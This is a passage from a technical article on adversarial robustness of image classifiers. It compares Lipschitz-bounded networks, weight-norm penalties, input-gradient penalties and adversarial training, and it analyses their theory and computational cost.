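When x changes, each distance changes by at most the length of that change, so g has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Since g is greater than ε on every image in A and less than −ε on every image in B, no perturbation of length ε changes the label.

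This shows that a suitable function exists, but not how to learn one. If g uses distances to the training images instead of to the whole classes, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new photograph the label of the closest training image and usually generalises poorly. The practical problem is to find a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that gives the correct class a large lead on images outside the training set.

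### Certified networks at larger scale

Until recently, most Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, and adding more brought little improvement. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion. Hu and colleagues report that it has higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8% at an l2 radius of 1. Its guarantees are deterministic, whereas randomised smoothing, the main alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and guarantees the majority label only with a stated probability.

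Hu and colleagues' training method moves each weight matrix X directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. Each update multiplies X by exp(A), where A is a matrix whose transpose is −A, which makes exp(A) orthogonal. The steps are small, so a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually enough to approximate exp(A). To stop approximation errors from building up, they set all the singular values of X back to 1 after each epoch. Parseval networks only pull the singular values towards 1, which leaves the norm of each layer uncertain.

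LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. It does not use attention, the central operation in transformers, because attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so its sensitivity can grow with the size of the input, and no single constant then bounds it for every input.

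An l2 radius of 1 is small for a large photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.5. An l2 guarantee would need a radius of about 12 to cover an l∞ attack at 8/255.

Liang and Huang measured the effect of this mismatch in an earlier network with orthogonal convolutions, published in 2019 and trained on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, and AutoAttack at an l∞ budget of 8/255 reduced this to 8.4%. The best defences at the time, which used adversarial training, had about 59.5% accuracy under the same attack.

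## Why results for linear networks weaken in nonlinear ones

The dual-norm argument works for a linear classifier because the response to a perturbation depends only on the weights and is the same at every input. With ReLUs between the layers, the response also depends on the input. A local version of the argument still holds, with the gradient of the score at each image replacing the weight vector, but the penalties proposed in 2019 do not measure that gradient.

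### The slope at an input

For a given image x, one can replace each layer of ReLUs with a diagonal matrix Φ that has a 1 for every active unit, whose input is positive, and a 0 for every inactive one. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the slope of the network at x as

J(x) = Wₘ Φₘ₋₁(x) Wₘ₋₁ ⋯ Φ₁(x) W₁

The list of ones and zeros is the activation pattern of x. Inputs with the same pattern form a region, and as long as x + δ stays in the same region as x, the perturbation δ changes the scores by exactly J(x)δ. Within a region the network is a linear classifier, so the dual-norm argument holds with the rows of J(x) in place of the weights.

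The joint penalty uses the product Wₘ⋯W₁, which leaves out the activation patterns. A network with one input and two hidden units shows how much this can matter:

f(x) = ReLU(cx) + ReLU(−cx) = c|x|

The first layer has weights c and −c, and the second has weights 1 and 1, so the product of the layers is c − c = 0 and the joint penalty is zero for every c. But only one of the two units is active at any nonzero x, so the slope is c for positive x and −c for negative x. Suppose the label is the sign of c|x| − 1. At x = 0, changing x by more than 1/c flips the label. Raising c from 1 to 100 lowers this threshold from 1 to 0.01, while the joint penalty stays at zero.

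The penalty can also be far too high. The function ReLU(cx − 10c) has a weight product of c, but its slope is zero for every x below 10.

For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, there is an exact account of what the joint penalty measures. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

f(x) − f(−x) = W₂W₁x

The penalty thus limits only how much the scores differ between an input and its negation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, negating an image does not produce a valid image, so this difference has little to do with classifying images.

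The MNIST network of Langenberg and colleagues used tanh, whose slope falls gradually from 1 at zero to 0.07 at 2. If the inputs to its hidden units stay near zero, J(x) is close to the plain product of the weight matrices, and the joint penalty is a fair substitute for a penalty on J(x). This may partly explain why the joint penalty helped there, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a ReLU network.

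The product of the norms doesn't have this defect. For c|x| the product of the spectral norms is 2c, twice the true slope.

### Moving weight between layers

Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's scores unchanged, but it can change a weight penalty greatly. For example, a network with incoming weights (100, −100), outgoing weights (1, 1) and no biases computes 100|x| and has a total l1 norm of 202. Changing the weights to (10, −10) and (10, 10) gives the same function with a total of 40, so the penalty falls by about four fifths with no gain in robustness.

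If the penalty covers both layers, this process has a floor. Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, where unit j has incoming weights wⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ. Rebalancing can lower the sum of squared weights to

2·Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₂

and no further. Each active unit adds a vector of length |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₂ to the gradient, so half of this floor is an upper bound on the network's slope in l2. Rescaling between layers therefore makes raw weight norms hard to interpret, but it does not make weight decay meaningless. A penalty on the first layer alone has no floor, as in a linear network.

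### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation removes the lower limit on the weight norms of the layers it follows. For each hidden unit, it subtracts the mean of the unit's input over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a trained scale γ and adds a trained shift. If a unit's inputs for three images are 1, 2 and 3, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the unit's weights changes the inputs to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which have the same normalised values. If we ignore the small constant that prevents division by zero, the l1, nuclear and spectral norms of such a layer can all shrink towards zero without changing any score.

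After training, a batch-normalised unit with weights w and learned scale γ divides by a stored standard deviation s instead of the batch's own, so its gradient has length γ‖w‖₂/s. Scaling w down reduces s by the same factor, which leaves this length unchanged. If w points in a direction in which the data hardly vary, s is small, and dividing by it amplifies any perturbation along that direction. A weight norm does not include s, so it does not measure this amplification.

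The penalty still affects training. Since scaling w leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient is perpendicular to w and doubles in size when w is halved. A step with the same learning rate then turns the weight vector through about four times the angle. Weight decay on a batch-normalised layer therefore acts largely as an increase in the learning rate. An l1 penalty can also change the direction of w by setting small weights to zero, but one cannot tell from a fall in the l1 norm how much of it came from a change in direction.

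### Small-norm networks that are not robust

Even without batch normalisation, the network with the smallest weights may be far from the most robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, biases and a single output N(x) whose sign is the predicted label.

They start from an earlier theorem about training with the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the total training loss falls below a fixed threshold, low enough that every training example is classified correctly, the direction of the parameter vector θ converges. Its limit satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of the problem

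minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

As its coefficient shrinks to zero, weight decay leads to the same optimization problem, by the argument used for linear classifiers. For a linear classifier without a bias, the solution is the separator most robust to l2 attacks.

An example from the paper shows how this fails with ReLUs. There are 784 input values and 784 training examples. Example i has the value 28 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and half the examples are labeled +1 and half −1. Two networks each have one hidden unit per example, with an outgoing weight equal to that example's label. If t is the input value in position i, unit i outputs ReLU(t/14 − 1) in the first network and ReLU(t/28) in the second. Both networks give every training example a margin of exactly 1.

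| | ReLU(t/14 − 1) | ReLU(t/28) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases, after rebalancing | 1,572 | 56 |
| Sum of squared weights only, after rebalancing | 112 | 56 |
| Tolerated l2 change | 14 | 1.41 |
| Tolerated l∞ change | 14 | 0.07 |

In the first network, each example activates one unit and leaves all the others well below their thresholds. In the second, the other units are exactly at zero, where a ReLU starts to respond, so an attacker can slightly raise the inputs of all 392 units with the opposite label. Together they outweigh the one unit that supports the correct label.

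The first layers of the two networks are multiples of the same matrix, so they have the same effective sparsity and effective rank. All four penalties on the weight matrices (layerwise l1, layerwise nuclear norm, norm of the product and product of the norms) are lower for the less robust network. The norm of the weights includes every hidden unit, but the response to a small perturbation depends only on the units that are already active or that the perturbation activates.

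The general theorem assumes that the m training inputs have length √d in d dimensions, that the inner product of any two has magnitude at most p, that m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), and that each label accounts for at least a share c of the examples. Then for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width, a single vector z flips the predicted label of every training example when the attacker subtracts it from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)), and it points in the direction of the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

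Robust networks exist for the same data. When p ≤ c′d for a constant c′ below 1, Vardi and colleagues construct a network with m hidden units that classifies every example correctly, even after any perturbation of l2 norm up to (1 − c′)√d/4. If the inner products stay bounded and m grows in proportion to d, the KKT networks fail under a perturbation of constant length, while the constructed network is robust to perturbations whose length grows like √d.

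The limit on m excludes most real datasets, so the paper also tests networks trained on random inputs, with as many as d^1.5 examples in up to 1,000 dimensions. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the prediction for every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest. These examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

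### Clustered data

That theorem covers only the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend it to new inputs and to training sets larger than the input dimension. Their data come from k Gaussian clusters, each with a single label. The cluster means have length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. With p now the largest magnitude of the inner product between two means, they assume

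k·(p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10

They also assume that the number of training examples is at least k·(ln d)² and at most a limit that grows faster than any power of d, and that each label applies to at least a share c of the clusters. With high probability, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions then classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a single perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)) flips nearly all of those labels. Another network with k hidden units is just as accurate and tolerates perturbations of length up to √d/8.

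Under these assumptions, the labels can also be separated by a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label. This classifier responds to perturbations towards all k clusters at once, which makes it fragile when k is large. Frei and colleagues prove that the small-norm ReLU networks have the same weakness, while the robust network responds near each input only to the direction of that input's cluster. The nearest-neighbour rule is also robust on this data when the clusters are tight, so the weakness is not inherent in the data.

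The assumption is hard to meet in practice. With perpendicular cluster means and σ = 1, even two clusters require inputs with about 1.4 million values. With very tight clusters (σ = 1/√d), the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allow at most nine clusters. Both theorems also concern l2 attacks and a penalty whose strength shrinks to zero, so they do not rule out a gain from a strong penalty. But they refute the general claim that, among networks that fit the data, those with smaller weights are more robust.

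### Directions the data do not use

Weight decay provably helps against one kind of attack. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study data that lie in a subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the input space. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs without biases, and they train only the first layer.

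Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a unit's weights. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value. The network therefore responds to perturbations that leave the subspace, although no training example ever gave it a reason to. With the standard initial variance of 1/d, the gradient in these directions has length at least

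√(kℓ/(2md))

at any input in the subspace with k active units, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and the data leave half the dimensions unused, this is about 0.35. When ℓ is large compared with the number of hidden units, Melamed and colleagues also prove that a short perturbation in these directions flips the label.

Weight decay removes the random remainder because the loss does nothing to maintain it. With learning rate η and a penalty of ½λ times the sum of squared weights, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After T steps the gradient in the unused directions is at most

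(1 − ηλ)ᵀ · √(2kℓ/(md))

With 784 inputs and ηλ = 0.0001, the length is guaranteed to be at most 1/√d, or 0.036, after about 37,000 steps. An attacker who stays in these directions then needs a perturbation about as long as the input, if the input has length √d and the score is about 1.

An l1 penalty can do the same faster when the unused directions are single pixels, such as a border that is blank in every image. At the same ηλ, soft thresholding reduces a typical initial weight of 0.036 to zero in about 360 steps. When the unused directions are not single pixels, the penalty may instead push weights out of the data subspace, as it did in the linear example with data along (2, 1, 1).

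This result is compatible with that of Vardi and colleagues, whose perturbation is a sum of training inputs and so lies inside the subspace, where the loss does act on the weights. Melamed and colleagues found the same division between directions inside and outside the subspace in an experiment on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. They reduced the initial weights instead of adding a penalty, which has the same effect on the unused directions. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for attacks perpendicular to the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed it for attacks within the subspace.

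Real images fit the assumption only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little in the others, so training changes the weights there too.

### From the weights to the gradient

The norm of J(x) at each image replaces the weight norm. If the attack is measured in l_p and the change in the scores in l_q, this norm is the largest value of ‖J(x)v‖_q over vectors v with ‖v‖_p = 1. When p and q are both ∞, it is the largest l1 norm of any row of J(x), which for a single score is the dual norm from the linear case. Moving weight between layers or shrinking the weights before batch normalisation doesn't change J(x), because J(x) depends only on the function the network computes. A penalty on the norm of J(x) can still fall when all the scores shrink together.

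Roth and colleagues prove that a form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising this norm at each training image. The training loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus λ times the largest change in the scores, ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖_q, that the attack finds within the budget. The theorem has these conditions:

- The perturbation budget is small enough that every allowed perturbation leaves the activation pattern unchanged.
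- The attack is PGD in the limit of an infinite step size, so that each step depends only on the current gradient.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.

Under the first condition, f(x + δ) − f(x) = J(x)δ, so the largest change in the output is ε times the operator norm of J(x). The rest of the theorem relates PGD to the power method, the standard way to compute a matrix's largest singular value. The power method multiplies a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result, and repeats until the direction of greatest stretch dominates. A PGD step amounts to the same two multiplications, because it passes an image forward through the network and a gradient back.

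Ordinary adversarial training meets only the last of these conditions. It uses the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image, takes small steps, and has a budget that crosses many regions. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence remains close as long as J(x) changes little within the budget. Their measurements support this for adversarially trained networks, which were nearly linear over the whole training budget, while ordinary networks were much less linear.

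They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a seven-layer convolutional network and WRN-28-10, and chose the penalty strengths to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Under a ten-step attack, the penalty on J(x) made the networks as robust as adversarial training did across the budgets they plotted. A penalty on the spectral norms of the layers barely improved robustness. It also left the singular values of J(x) at test images almost unchanged, whereas the other two methods greatly reduced them.

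Like Liang and Huang, Roth and colleagues point out that a global bound reflects steep parts of the function where there are no images. Adversarial training and the penalty on J(x) both enlarged the linear regions around test images, but not around random points. Batch normalisation, which their convolutional networks used, may be another reason the results for linear networks weaken. The penalty on J(x) was successful, but it depends on the data and takes as much computation as adversarial training.

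### Adversarial training as an average l1 penalty

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, drop the condition that the budget must fit inside one region. They let it shrink to zero while the training set and the network grow. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. The objective is

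average loss + ε·(average push) + λ·(weight decay)

The push is the most an attacker can raise f(x) within the budget for an image with label 0, or lower it for an image with label 1, divided by ε. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is |f(x) − y|, the first two terms add up to exactly the adversarial loss. For label 0, the clean loss is f(x), and adding the largest possible rise gives the largest value of f within the budget. With cross-entropy, the objective is only a variant of adversarial training.

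Suppose ε and λ both go to zero with λ/ε approaching a positive constant α, slowly enough compared with the growth of the data and the network. A schedule of ε = λ = n^(−1/3) for n examples and n hidden units qualifies. Under mild conditions on the loss and the data, a subsequence of the optimal networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises

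average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α·B(f)

for l∞ attacks, where B(f) is the smallest weight decay with which any such network, however wide, can represent f. For other attacks, the dual norm replaces the l1 norm. If f is linear, its gradient is w everywhere and the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. The l1 penalty on the weights of a linear classifier is thus a special case of an average l1 penalty on gradients. Weight decay appears as a separate term and does not do the gradient term's work.

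The theorem describes a choice among classifiers with equal expected loss, so it matters only when such ties exist. If both classes occur throughout the input space and the loss is cross-entropy, only one function minimizes expected loss, and ordinary training with enough data would approach it too. The theorem therefore does not explain how much robustness adversarial training provides at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

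The measurements show more than the proof does. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several l∞ budgets and a fixed weight decay coefficient, and also examined existing ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. In both, adversarial training lowered the average l1 norm of the input gradients and brought more of their entries close to zero. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training against l2 attacks increased sparsity as measured by the Hoyer index, a rescaled version of the ratio of l1 norm to l2 norm.

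These results suggest another explanation for the sparse weights that Langenberg and colleagues (2019) found after adversarial training. In a linear classifier, a sparse gradient and sparse weights are the same thing. In a deep network, l∞-adversarial training favours sparse gradients, and the first-layer weights may become sparser because that is one way to produce them. A penalty that makes the weights sparse does not necessarily make the gradients sparse or small.

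### Penalising the input gradient directly

If the gradient is what matters, one can penalise it without running a full attack. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a condition under which this works. Let the lead be the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. No perturbation of size up to ε changes a correct label if

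ε·‖∇lead(x)‖∗ + ω(ε) ≤ lead(x)

where ω(ε) is the largest error, over all images and all perturbations within the budget, of treating the lead as a linear function. In a linear classifier with two classes ω is zero, and the condition is the familiar one for the worst-case margin. In a deep network ω can be large, so a small gradient at the image is not enough. Finlay and Oberman can only estimate ω, which makes their bound a heuristic and not a certificate.

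The training objective is L + (λ/2)·‖∇ₓL‖∗², where L is the training loss at the image x. For l∞ attacks, ‖∇ₓL‖∗² is the squared l1 norm of the gradient.

A penalty on the gradient of the loss, rather than the gradient of the margin, can shrink without the network becoming more robust. In a two-class network with logistic loss, take an image with margin 1 at which the margin's gradient has norm 1. The gradient of the loss then has norm 0.27. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves the decision boundary unchanged and raises both the margin and the norm of its gradient to 10, but it lowers the norm of the loss gradient to 0.00045. The penalty almost vanishes because the loss is nearly flat at the image, although it rises steeply a short distance away. This is a form of gradient masking.

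The way Finlay and Oberman compute the penalty partly closes this loophole. They find the direction d in which the loss rises fastest for the chosen norm, take a short step of length h along it, and penalise

( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

This includes some of the linearisation error over the distance h. It also avoids differentiating through the gradient, which is slow in large networks.

The test for gradient masking used four attacks, one of them gradient-free, on 1,000 images and counted the most successful attack on each image. These are the accuracies for a ResNeXt-34, a type of residual network, on CIFAR-10 under l∞ attacks.

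| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

The gain over ordinary training is far larger than any that Liu and colleagues or Liang and Huang got from weight penalties on CIFAR-10, though the networks and attacks differ. At 2/255, the network trained with the stronger gradient penalty comes within two points of the best adversarially trained network. At 8/255, it is 12.7 points behind the network adversarially trained at that perturbation size, although its clean accuracy is seven points higher. Finlay and Oberman report a gap of about five points, which matches the table only for the network adversarially trained at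 2/255.

On ImageNet, a squared l2 gradient penalty raised a ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label was among the network's five highest scores) from 9.8% to 47.2% under an l∞ attack at 2/255. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%. The experiment had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

The larger gap at the larger budget would be expected if the linear approximation becomes less accurate with distance. A related reason, according to Roth and colleagues, is that a single gradient corresponds to one step of the power method and may miss the direction in which the network is most sensitive. The objective of Lunk and colleagues avoids both problems because its second term covers the whole neighbourhood of each image. In their 2026 CIFAR-10 experiments, it gave slightly higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under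 a 20-step PGD attack. But evaluating that term requires searching each neighbourhood for the worst perturbation, the computation that a weight penalty was supposed to avoid.

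## What the penalties and adversarial training cost to compute

A weight penalty could be worth using even if it doesn't match the robustness of adversarial training, provided it takes much less compute. Per training step, the l1 penalty adds almost no compute, and in a small network the other 2019 penalties also take far less than PGD with many steps. The saving is smaller compared with newer forms of adversarial training that use only one or two attack steps, and searching for a good λ can cancel it.

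### Counting one training step

Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying a weight by a number and adding the result to a running total, so the multiply-add is a convenient unit for measuring computation. For each image, a fully connected layer takes one multiply-add per weight on the forward pass. The backward pass takes two, one for the gradient with respect to the weights and one for the gradient with respect to the layer's input. An ordinary training step with P weights and B images therefore takes about 3PB multiply-adds.

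K-step PGD runs K forward and backward passes for the attack, then one more to update the weights, which makes K + 1 in all. This count is too high in practice, since the attack doesn't need gradients with respect to the weights. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a convolutional network on MNIST, using an RTX 3090 GPU and batches of 30 images. Their timings fit

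seconds per epoch ≈ 5.4 + 2.65K

An ordinary epoch takes 5.4 seconds, and each attack step adds about half that time. Seven steps therefore multiply the training time by about 4.4, and forty steps by about 20. The K + 1 rule, where K is the number of attack steps, gives 8 and 41.

The l1 penalty takes one pass over the weights, which adds λ·sign(w) to each weight's gradient. For a network with P weights and a batch of B examples, this takes P operations, compared with 3PB for the forward and backward passes, or about a quarter of a percent when B is 128. The computation for each of the weight penalties stays the same as the batch grows, while the computation for an attack grows in proportion to batch size.

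The nuclear norm requires a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ of each layer, which takes on the order of m²n operations for an m × n matrix with m ≤ n. If no singular value is zero, the gradient of the norm is UVᵀ, which is W with every singular value replaced by 1. A gradient step on the penalty therefore lowers every singular value by ηλ, the learning rate times the penalty weight. If some singular values are zero, the norm has a kink, and UVᵀ restricted to the non-zero singular values is one of several valid subgradients (slopes of flat surfaces that touch the function at that point and never rise above it). Plain steps then overshoot zero, as they do with the l1 penalty. Soft thresholding of the singular values avoids the overshoot, but as Scarvelis and Solomon (2024) point out in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, it also needs a decomposition at every step.

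### The small MNIST network

For the MNIST network of Langenberg and colleagues, which they trained on batches of 128 images, the counts for one step are:

| Operation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|
| l1 penalty on every layer | 0.02 million |
| Joint penalty, matrix products only | 0.17 million |
| Nuclear norm of every layer, before constants | 0.35 million |
| Ordinary forward and backward pass | 6.7 million |
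| PGD training with 20 attack steps, counted as 21 passes | 141 million |

The figure for the joint penalty assumes that the multiplication starts at the output. Multiplying the 10 × 20 output matrix by the four 20 × 20 matrices takes 16,000 multiply-adds, and the last product, with the 20 × 784 input matrix, takes 156,800. Starting at the input would take 1.4 million in total, because every product would have 784 columns.

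Langenberg and colleagues say the joint penalty takes less computation than the nuclear norm and recommend it as a way to avoid decompositions, but they report no timings. The operation counts support their claim if the products start at the output. Computing the gradient triples the joint penalty's count to about 0.52 million operations, or 8% of an ordinary pass. If the constant for the decompositions is ten, the nuclear norm takes about half an ordinary pass. Both are small compared with PGD's 20 extra passes. In a network this small, though, a GPU may spend more time starting each operation than doing the arithmetic, so these counts are only a rough guide to running time.

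Starting at the output amounts to sending one vector per class back through the network with the nonlinear functions removed, so the joint penalty takes about as much computation as adding one image per class to the batch. Ten classes add little to a batch of 128, but with 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the penalty would take as much computation as nearly eight ordinary passes, about the same as seven-step PGD training.

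Convolutional layers also complicate the joint penalty. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the first two reshaped kernels are 32 × 9 and 32 × 288, so they can't be multiplied together. Langenberg and colleagues specify the reshaped kernels as the matrices for the joint penalty, but their published results for this network include only the l1 and nuclear-norm penalties. Applying the joint penalty there would require sending the class vectors back through the convolutions themselves.

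### A large convolutional layer

The last convolutional layers of ResNet-18 have 512 filters, each with 512 × 3 × 3 weights, so the reshaped kernel is 512 × 4,608 and m²n is about 1.2 billion. In the version of the network used for CIFAR-10, such a layer applies its filters at 4 × 4 positions, and the forward and backward passes on 128 images take about 14.5 billion multiply-adds. Ignoring constant factors, the decomposition adds about 8% to that computation. With a constant of ten, it nearly doubles the layer's computation.

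Operation counts understate the time a decomposition takes on a GPU. A GPU is fast when it can do thousands of independent multiplications at once, as in a matrix product. A decomposition is a long series of smaller transformations, many of which depend on the result of the one before, which leaves much of the GPU idle.

When n is much larger than m, the trainer can shift most of the work into matrix products by forming WWᵀ, a 512 × 512 matrix whose eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values. Forming it takes 1.2 billion multiply-adds, but the part that parallelises poorly is then only of order 512³, or 134 million. The penalty is meant to remove small singular values, but squaring makes them much smaller relative to the large ones, so rounding errors affect them more.

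### Ways round the decomposition

For a penalty on the spectral norm, the power method (also called power iteration) is enough. One round on the 512 × 4,608 kernel takes 4.7 million multiply-adds, 256 times fewer than m²n. Since the weights change little between training steps, the trainer can start from the previous step's vector and usually needs only one new round. The power method finds only the largest singular value, so it isn't enough for the nuclear norm, which depends on all of them.

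The factorised form replaces W with a product of two matrices and penalises half the sum of their squared entries. By the factorisation formula, this penalty is at least the nuclear norm of W. Scarvelis and Solomon credit this substitute to Rennie and Srebro (2005). The gradient of the penalty is just the factors. For the kernel above, a 512 × 512 factor and a 512 × 4,608 factor have 11% more weights than W, so the layer takes about 11% more compute to run and needs no decomposition. Limiting the inner dimension to 64 would cut the number of weights to 14% of the original, but would also cap the rank at 64 in advance. The penalty equals the nuclear norm only once training has balanced the factors. Until then it is larger, so training may take a different course than it would with the nuclear norm itself.

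Scarvelis and Solomon extend the idea from weights to the slope J(x) of the whole network. They split the network into an early part h and a late part g. If the minimisation runs over all smooth functions, penalising the average nuclear norm of J(x) reaches the same minimum as penalising half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the slopes of g and h. They estimate each squared norm by adding slight random noise to that part's input and measuring the squared change in its output. In practice, one noisy evaluation of each part is enough, which adds about one forward pass in total. The penalty depends on the data, and they tested it on image denoising and representation learning, not on attacks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proposes using the same substitute to push J(x) towards rank one at the training examples.

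A third method computes UVᵀ by matrix products alone. The Newton–Schulz iteration starts from X = W/c, with c large enough that no singular value exceeds 1, and repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each round changes a singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, the same formula as the Parseval update with β = 0.5. This moves the value towards 1 and doesn't change the singular directions. A singular value of 0.1 reaches 0.998 after eight rounds, but one of 0.001 reaches only about 0.026. If the trainer stops after eight rounds, the penalty shrinks the smallest singular values only in proportion to their size, like weight decay, and doesn't set them to zero. Eight rounds on the large kernel take 19 billion multiply-adds, which is more than the layer's ordinary pass, though these operations suit a GPU.

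The simplest way to reduce the computation is to decompose less often. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, capped the singular values of each convolution only periodically, and the clean test error of a residual network on CIFAR-10 still fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. A trainer could likewise apply the nuclear norm penalty by soft thresholding every 100 steps with a threshold 100 times larger, which would divide the computation by 100. However, the loss can make the small singular values grow again between decompositions. Goldblum and colleagues also avoided decomposing at every step by lowering the rank only during the final fine-tuning.

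### The reshaped kernel and the true convolution

The decomposition so far is of the reshaped kernel, not the whole convolution. With m channels on an n × n grid, the convolution has mn² singular values, but the reshaped kernel has only m. Sedghi and colleagues note that the largest singular values of the two are often quite different.

Each input value appears in at most k² patches of size k × k, so the spectral norm of the convolution is at most k times that of the reshaped kernel. The 3 × 3 filter with every weight equal to 1/3 falls short of this limit only because of the image's edges. Langenberg and colleagues justify using the reshaped kernel by assuming that patches do not overlap, in which case the convolution has the same singular values as the kernel, each repeated once per patch. This argument fails when filters move one pixel at a time, because their patches overlap.

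Decomposing the full matrix of a convolution takes on the order of n⁶m³ operations, which is too many to run during training. Sedghi and colleagues reduce this to n²m²(m + log n) for convolutions whose edges wrap around. A Fourier transform of the kernel splits the convolution into n² separate m × m matrices, one for each frequency, whose singular values together make up those of the whole convolution. A GPU can decompose these matrices in parallel, and the researchers think this is why their TensorFlow version ran much faster than their NumPy version.

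The table below gives the values of these formulas, without constants or the logarithmic term, for one layer from the first stage and one from the last stage of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Operation | 64 channels, 32 × 32 grid | 512 channels, 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward pass, 128 images | 14.5 billion | 14.5 billion |
| One power iteration on the reshaped kernel | 0.07 million | 4.7 million |
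| Decomposition of the reshaped kernel | 2.4 million | 1.2 billion |
| True convolution by Fourier transform | 268 million | 2.1 billion |
| True convolution as one matrix | 281 trillion | 550 billion |

Using the true convolution multiplies the computation for the early layer's decomposition by over 100 but less than doubles it for the late layer. Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, object that even the Fourier method takes many more operations than the convolution itself. That is true for a single image, with about 57 times as many in the late layer, but one decomposition serves the whole batch. They also object to the method's memory use, because it pads the kernel to the size of the image. In the early layer, this turns 36,864 weights into 4.2 million numbers.

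To reduce the computation, they replace the layer with three: a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a k × k convolution on the reduced channels, and another 1 × 1 convolution that restores them. If the two 1 × 1 convolutions have orthonormal weights, the three layers together have the same non-zero singular values as the k × k convolution. Reducing 512 channels to 128 cuts the computation for the decompositions by a factor of 64, but it limits what the layer can compute.

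Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping them around, so the Fourier values are approximate for these networks. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) gives a method for adjusting the values and derives three bounds on the spectral norm. Other upper bounds take less computation but are less accurate.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Comparing the penalties with 20-step or 40-step PGD exaggerates their computational advantage, because researchers have found ways to do adversarial training with less computation. One approach updates the perturbation and the weights from the same backward pass. Another takes a single attack step from a random starting point. However, single-step training is prone to gradient masking, and Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed completely under PGD.

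Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, use a nuclear norm to prevent this in their method NuAT, but they apply it to the predictions and not to the weights. For a batch of images X and attacked copies X̃, the loss is

L(X) + λ·‖f(X̃) − f(X)‖∗

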